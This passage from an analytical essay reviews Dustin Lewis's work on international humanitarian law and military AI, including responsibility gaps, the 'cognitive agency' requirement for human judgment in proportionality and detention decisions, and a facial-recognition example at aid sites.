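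Lewis also applied the method to individuals. The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, so he suggested that AI might need to be used in a way that lets a person intend the act and be aware of the circumstances. If a system leaves everyone ignorant of what it will attack, an army could escape criminal liability because it doesn't understand its own weapons well enough.

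Lewis anticipated two objections. The first was that a framework built on existing obligations ignores the demand for new ones. He replied that it was disputed whether those demands were detailed enough, and that a full list of what the law already requires would help States on either side of the deadlock. This is persuasive, since a State that wants a new treaty needs to know what the old ones leave out. The second objection was that international law's rules on responsibility are less developed for armed groups than for States. Lewis answered that IHL applies equally to all parties to a conflict, so the list could apply to armed groups with suitable changes. This reply is weaker, because equal duties under IHL do not supply the missing rules on who answers for an armed group's breach, or how.

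Later that year, in *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, Lewis (2020) recommended that States, international organizations and armed groups form and publicly express positions on the main legal issues, take measures concerning their own conduct, and take steps concerning the behavior of others. For the drone program, a government might announce whether it thinks retraining calls for a new legal review, carry out such reviews itself, and press its allies to do the same.

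Lewis thought no pathway was sufficient alone, but each was arguably necessary if international law was to be, or become, fit for purpose. The first pathway follows from his work with Modirzadeh and Blum on State silence. If silence rarely has legal force, governments that want to influence the law on AI have to state their positions. He discussed these ideas in June 2022 on the podcast Law and the Future of War. By July he was also an associate senior researcher at SIPRI.

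### What it takes to respect the law

In October 2022 Lewis published a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that extended this reasoning to everyone who has to apply the law. He wrote that "respecting" international law requires people to apply and observe it in what they do, and to help ensure that violators are held responsible. On this definition, a State that attacks only lawful targets but destroys every record that could be used to check its attacks does not fully respect the law.

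Lewis set out eight preconditions for those who act for a State or an international organization, six for outsiders such as other governments' lawyers and international judges, and five for those who apply the ICC Statute. Each set begins with the premise that only humans can exercise and implement international law, so they may not hand this role, even partly, to an artificial agent. He presented this premise as an arguable reading of existing law, and most of the preconditions that follow depend on it.

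The other seven preconditions apply to people acting for a State and follow the order of an operation. Before using an AI tool, these people must understand well enough how it performs and what effects it will have in the circumstances, identify which law binds their State, and assess whether the use would be lawful. They must impose whatever limits the law requires, and revise them if the circumstances or the system's dependencies change materially. Afterwards, they must assess whether the use complied with the law and whether the State is responsible for any violation. If it is, they must help bring about the consequences, such as ending the violation and making reparation.

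For his second precondition, Lewis asked for an understanding of the system's performance, effects and dependencies. His wording suggests a standard somewhere between requiring an explanation of each result, which would rule out much of the AI that armed forces want, and requiring only a general idea of what the tool is for, which would rule out almost nothing. Thorough testing in realistic conditions can supply much of this understanding even if no one can explain why the drone program marked a particular man. It cannot do so if the program moves to a front unlike any on which engineers tested it.

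The preconditions for outsiders are harder to meet. A foreign legal adviser or a judge must be able to tell that a State used AI, attribute the use to that State, identify the relevant law and assess a possible violation. Lewis described the obstacle as a possible "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technology that is already opaque. Better engineering could make the technology less opaque, but it would not remove the secrecy. He also acknowledged that he had worked mainly from English-language materials, which is a significant limitation for research on technology that China and Russia are also developing.

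### War crimes and the alleged responsibility gap

In November 2023, Lewis returned to autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody would answer for the harm they cause. *War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Lewis 2023) distinguished three terms that participants in the debate often confuse. Responsibility covers both a State's responsibility for a wrongful act and a person's criminal responsibility for a war crime. Liability, in this article, refers to the State, and Lewis outlined three legal concepts of it. Accountability means that someone must explain the conduct, and that political, legal, social or other consequences follow if the explanation is missing or inadequate. This meaning is narrower than in the 2016 report, which used accountability as the general heading for every way of answering for a war algorithm.

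If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for an armored vehicle and kills the passengers, the State's parliament or allies can demand an explanation even if the commander has committed no war crime and the State has breached no obligation. Someone who says that there is a "gap" therefore has to specify what is missing. Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to the journal issue containing the article, thought the distinction between State and individual responsibility important for framing possible gaps properly. Lewis clarified the argument about an accountability gap but did not decide it. He treated the gap as an allegation and called for more detailed legal and practical analysis.

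Bérénice Boutin of the Asser Institute in The Hague had reached a firmer conclusion a year earlier. She concluded in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that there is no responsibility gap where States are concerned. She accepted that State responsibility depends on human conduct, but argued that if an operator has no real control over the outcome, the relevant conduct may be someone else's. When a soldier uses image recognition as a visual aid, the soldier's acts can be attributed to the State. When an air-defense system fires automatically, the relevant acts are those of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. Some systems fall in between, recommending targets to an operator who may have no time to assess them. For these, the State may answer for the operator's conduct or, if the operator's control was superficial, for the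 decision to adopt the system.

Boutin made a good case on attribution, but Lewis's preconditions are still needed. A claimant must still prove a breach, which may be impossible if nobody can reconstruct what the weapon did. Boutin's answer was to apply the law earlier, when a State develops or buys the technology. She argued that States must design AI to comply with their obligations, test what they buy from others, and halt or rethink any system that cannot be made compliant. She based this on existing duties, including the duty in the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for IHL, and the duty to conduct legal reviews, which she thought could cover AI that is not itself a weapon. These duties are a firmer basis for demands about design than Lewis's extrapolation in the Moscow article, although neither of them showed that every use of AI must be reconstructable.

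In the same journal issue as Lewis's article, Abhimanyu G. Jain argued that an attacker who hits civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking them. If he is right, the State may have committed no breach, even if the attack on the bus can be attributed to it. Gaeta and Bo were not fully convinced, because the ban has no exception for mistakes and the general rules on State responsibility do not list error as an excuse. Boutin raised the possibility that States might debate strict liability for military AI, which could make them liable for harm from a hazardous technology even if they had taken care.

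## Human judgment as a legal requirement, 2024 to 2026

Most of the preconditions in Lewis's 2022 chapter depended on the premise that only humans can exercise and implement international law. In 2024 he discussed his ideas on human and artificial intelligence in war with audiences in The Hague, Geneva, Bern, Seoul and Kyiv. In *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), Lewis and Hannah Sweeney, a graduate researcher at PILAC, argued for that premise. They added a second, that the people who carry out a State's obligations in war must apply their minds to the task in a particular way.

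No rule of international law on armed conflict expressly mentions AI, so Lewis and Sweeney asked what assumptions about human thinking underlie the existing rules. They focused on what States must do and on State responsibility for failing to do it, whereas much of the earlier debate had concerned war crimes.

### Why only humans can perform a State's obligations

A State can act only through people, such as ministers and military commanders, to whom it gives legal capacity, the power to act in its name. Governments had no other way to act when they laid the foundations of the existing law. As far as Lewis and Sweeney know, nothing in the law of armed conflict gives this capacity to a machine. They conclude that, arguably, only humans can "administer the performance" of a State's obligations under that law, which means ensuring that the State does what each rule requires. On this view, a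 State that left an obligation entirely to an AI system would not have performed it, however well the system worked.

They reach the same conclusion from the rules on attribution. If an AI system did something that nobody could ascribe to a person acting for the State, there would be no conduct to attribute to the State. The responsibility gap that Lewis had treated as an allegation in 2023 might then become real.

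Government statements are consistent with this view. Under the US law-of-war manual, persons, not weapons, must comply with the law. Ten States, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, wrote in a 2024 working paper that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to conflicts and individuals, but not on machines. Russia put responsibility on the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use. Lewis and Sweeney found no State that took the opposite view.

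Lewis and Sweeney considered two objections. One is that there is too little evidence that the law reserves this capacity for humans, since legislators and courts have given some legal status to corporations, rivers and, in Argentina, a puma. They found no comparable case for AI, and they think the status quo arguably holds until States deliberately try to change it. But they admit that the lack of contrary statements does not amount to acceptance, which is consistent with Lewis's earlier work on silence.

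The other objection is that the assumption is out of date because machines may soon do some of the mental work better than people. Lewis and Sweeney reply that this confuses carrying out a task with administering an obligation. A program may count civilians more accurately than any officer, but that does not make it a representative of the State.

That reply is convincing, but the government statements support less than Lewis and Sweeney need. Most of the statements concern who is responsible for a violation. A government can accept that responsibility never passes to a machine and still think that, once its officers have decided to switch on an automatic air-defense system, they don't have to consider each missile it fires at. Boutin had already attributed the acts of such systems to the people who deploy them. Since a person nearly always makes the decision to deploy, the humans-only premise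 rules out very little by itself.

### What cognitive agency requires

Lewis and Sweeney therefore add that these humans must exercise "cognitive agency". They define it as a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by which one or more people with legal capacity to act for the State ensure that the cognitive tasks in an obligation are carried out. These tasks are the mental steps the obligation requires, such as estimating how many civilians are near a target.

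"Conscientious" means the person acts with awareness of the legal obligation. "Intentional" means the person intends to carry it out in good faith, including its cognitive tasks. The person must also ensure that each task is performed to a sufficient standard, whether by a human or, if the law permits AI to have a part in that task, by an AI system or a human relying on one.

A commander who weighs civilian deaths against the value of a target is performing an obligation of the State, because the State has given him the capacity to do so on its behalf. A civilian who decides whether to flee a city also performs many cognitive tasks, but she is not performing any State obligation.

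Cognitive agency also differs from the guilty state of mind required for a war-crimes conviction. Suppose an officer approves forty recommended strikes in an hour without reading the files. He may not have intended to kill civilians, and a court might acquit him. His State could still be in breach, because nobody did the thinking that its obligations required. Lewis and Sweeney say that such "rubber stamping" would arguably fail their test. The officer's approval is a human act attributable to the State, but it lacks an adequate operation of mind.

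Their framework does not prohibit AI in general. They suggest that people might sometimes be obliged to use it, for example if a well-validated system gave a fuller and more accurate picture of where civilians were.

### Proportionality, task by task

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack that may be expected to harm civilians or civilian objects excessively in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". International criminal tribunals have asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Some military manuals require the commander to obtain the best possible intelligence.

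Lewis and Sweeney derived eight cognitive tasks from the rule. They did not say which tasks AI may perform, so the comments below are only illustrations. Suppose a decision-support system, which advises on attacks but does not carry them out, recommends an air strike on a warehouse full of enemy rockets beside an apartment block.

1. Gather information about civilians in the area at the time. The system could count people in drone video and track phone signals, but it might miss a family without phones in a basement.
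2. Gather information about civilian objects. It could compare satellite images with a register of schools and hospitals, though a clinic that opened last week would not be in the register.
3. Gather information about the military advantage and evaluate it. Software might estimate how many rockets the warehouse holds. What their loss is worth depends on the enemy's other stocks and on the commander's plans.
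4. Consider whether the information is good enough. The system could give the age of each image and mark places that no sensor has covered. An officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot do this task at all.
5. Estimate the harm to civilians. A computer model could compare different bombs and times of day, and give a range of likely deaths for each.
6. Judge how much harm would be excessive. A programmer could enter a limit, say five deaths for a rocket store, but the program would then be applying a value judgment that somebody made without knowing about this warehouse.
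7. Compare the expected harm with the expected advantage in light of that judgment. If there is a numerical limit, any computer can do this. If there is none, somebody has to weigh rockets against lives.
8. Refrain from launching an attack that may be excessive. The system could withhold its recommendation. If the army instead let it attack unless someone objected within ten seconds, the officer might have no time for any of the other tasks.

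Software seems most useful here for counting and estimating, and least suited to deciding how many lives the rockets are worth. Lewis and Sweeney treat that value judgment as part of cognitive agency, though they acknowledge that one could call it a separate, moral kind of agency. A State might reserve it for humans and leave the rest to machines, but the tasks depend on one another. If the program misses twelve people in the basement, an officer may think carefully about whether three deaths would be excessive and then approve an attack that kills fifteen.

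The paper's other example is a State's internment of foreign civilians in its own territory, which must meet the "absolutely necessary" test that Lewis had discussed in 2020. The tasks involved begin with defining what counts as a threat to the State's security and end with reconsidering each case at least twice a year. An army that reran the same risk model on the same data every six months would get the same score each time, so it probably would not have reconsidered the case.

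### Is it really existing law?

Lewis and Sweeney concede that "cognitive agency" is not a recognized term of international law, and that legal doctrine does not explicitly make it a condition for performing an obligation. They also note that many languages may have no exact equivalent of "agency". A research assistant offered three Russian translations, which mean roughly the capacity for independent action, the capacity to make decisions and active legal capacity. This is a practical problem because the concept is meant to help governments compare their positions. Even so, Lewis and Sweeney maintain that they are describing the standard account of the law in new words, not proposing a new policy.

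That is easiest to accept for rules that expressly call for mental work, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Lewis and Sweeney also cite Additional Protocol I in support, since it addresses some of its precautions, including one on proportionality, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But they go further, asserting that every IHL obligation contains cognitive tasks that a human must perform. Plain prohibitions are hard to reconcile with this claim, because a State that has never owned a blinding laser complies with the ban on using one even if nobody in its army has ever thought about the ban.

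The same difficulty arises if an officer rubber-stamps a strike that proves proportionate on any reasonable view of the evidence. Lewis and Sweeney call cognitive agency a constitutive element of performance, so on their view the State has arguably still failed to perform its obligation. A skeptic would say that the officer was reckless and the State was lucky, but that the State did not break the rule. Lewis and Sweeney deduce their answer from the theory behind the law and assumptions about how it is meant to work, and a government that does not share those assumptions can reject their answer.

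A different challenge comes from research on how people behave when they work with machines. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that agency in such settings is "distributed", meaning that the capacity to choose and act emerges from the interaction between soldiers and software, and nobody can understand it by studying either alone. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes a spectrum from ways of working that leave more room for human judgment to those that leave more to the machine.

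Several pressures lead people to defer to machines. People tend to trust automated outputs over their own reasoning, especially under stress, a pattern known as automation bias. They may also have more data than they can read, and operators of some air-defense systems have only seconds to authorize fire. Bode warns that a human "in the loop" may then have no real influence on the decision but still be blamed for it.

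Lewis and Sweeney's claim is about whose thinking the law requires, and Bode's is about how that thinking happens in practice, so hers does not refute theirs. Bode also agrees that international law is built around human accountability, and she wants people to remain able to exercise their agency. But her account shows a weakness in Lewis and Sweeney's definition. An officer who knows the rule and sincerely wants to follow it may still trust the software far too much. The officer is conscientious and intentional in Lewis and Sweeney's sense, because both words describe an attitude to the obligation and not to the machine. The only part of the definition the officer might fail is the requirement that each task meet a sufficient standard, and they did not say what that standard is for any of the eight tasks in their proportionality example.

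### Military AI in 2026

In January 2025 Lewis and Sweeney wrote that most armed forces in most wars did not yet rely on AI for military operations. That may still be true numerically, since they counted more than 120 armed conflicts, but it is no longer a good description of how the most powerful armed forces fight.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, described the adoption of military AI as a global phenomenon. In the US-led strikes on Iran that began in late February, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to help choose priority targets and munitions. Senior officials gave AI-enabled targeting much of the credit for the campaign's speed and scale, but some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties.

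Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum had discussed in 2017. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) use it as an example of "intention creep", because operators repurposed a tool for analyzing video to use it for targeting. A legal review of the original tool might not cover the new use. They also think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle pass a formal legal review, because the problem is more how the armed forces use them. Cognitive agency is a useful concept here because it concerns whether people who receive hundreds of recommendations can think about each one.

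Armed forces may reply that war leaves no time for this. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that chooses an AI-enabled method, and so has less time to check targets, cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The organization also wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI, which goes much further than anything Lewis has proposed, but its argument about time does not depend on one. The same argument would help answer an officer who says he had only ten seconds to object.

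### From New York to Kyiv

Lewis and Sweeney ended their paper by asking States whether the people responsible for a particular obligation may rely on AI for any of the cognitive tasks it involves and, if so, under what conditions those people can still exercise the necessary operation of mind. They expected some governments to reserve every task for humans and others to permit extensive reliance on AI.

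On February 28, 2025, PILAC presented the framework to more than 90 diplomats from dozens of UN member and observer States at a workshop at Egypt's mission to the UN in New York. PILAC organized the workshop with the mission and the African Union's legal office. According to Harvard Law School, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich of New York University first explained algorithms using cooking recipes. Modirzadeh and Lewis then covered the law on attacks, detention and responsibility, drawing extensively on the new paper. Modirzadeh said that all States make and interpret international law and benefit from reliable information and independent research. The diplomats' attendance is not evidence that any government adopted the framework.

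By the time of the ICRC's exchange on weapons reviews in Kyiv on April 15, 2026, Lewis was concentrating on how to apply the legal requirement of human judgment. HLS PILAC reports that he called for an account of how, for each obligation, human decision-makers keep exercising "sufficient cognitive agency" when they use AI. He also introduced a structured tool, still in development, to help lawyers, engineers and military planners produce that account together.

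The word "sufficient" makes explicit that cognitive agency comes in degrees. This is more realistic than an all-or-nothing test, since a tired officer with a good map and five minutes to decide can exercise some judgment, though not ideal judgment. The word also makes it more obvious that there is no threshold for how much agency is enough.

### Facial recognition at an aid site

In a July 2026 paper, Lewis and Taha Wiheba, a program fellow at PILAC, applied the framework to relief and protection, which Lewis had raised in 2020. They found relatively few public examples of States relying extensively on AI for humanitarian activities, and wanted government lawyers to form views before political and operational pressure left little time to think. The paper appears to be Lewis's latest publication on AI as of early December 2026.

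The two propose five considerations for officials. In one of their examples, a State wants to use facial recognition where displaced people collect aid, because some are reportedly collecting twice and others may be getting nothing. The application compares each face with a database of registered recipients and returns a match, a non-match or uncertainty, and an official then reviews the result.

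Officials would first identify the legal obligation and the humanitarian aim. Here the State must not discriminate unlawfully in providing relief, and the aim is to reach civilians in need. Next they would list the cognitive tasks, such as finding out who needs help, deciding who is eligible and judging whether turning someone away would be unlawful discrimination. They would then establish what part the software plays in practice. A non-match might only prompt a conversation with the official, or it might effectively determine whether the person receives food.

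The fourth consideration is whether the software would help or harm the humanitarian purpose. It might reduce duplicate claims and speed up distribution, but it might also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. For example, it might wrongly reject 10 of every 1,000 people in one group and 50 of every 1,000 in another. The database may be incomplete, and someone could later use the face scans for surveillance, detention or targeting.

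Finally, officials would ask whether the responsible person could exercise sufficient cognitive agency. Lewis and Wiheba say this person may need to understand and evaluate the results, recognize when a non-match should not lead to exclusion, and take responsibility for the decision. An official who cannot see how the system reached the result, and who has a long line of hungry people waiting, may be unable to do any of this.

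This partly repairs the weakness in the 2025 definition. An official who knows the law and means well, but has no way to challenge the software, would probably no longer pass. The paper is less clear about the legal consequences of an unfavorable answer. Its considerations combine legal obligations with humanitarian policy, so a government could find that facial recognition would undermine people's dignity without learning whether using it would be unlawful. Lewis and Wiheba offered no categorical conclusions because they thought the answer would vary with the activity, the tool and the conflict.

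States discussed military AI more broadly in informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, and the UN's disarmament research institute announced a new forum on the subject in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Lewis's framework fits these discussions better than it fits the separate talks on autonomous weapons, because it also covers detention, relief and software that only gives advice. The weapons talks ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
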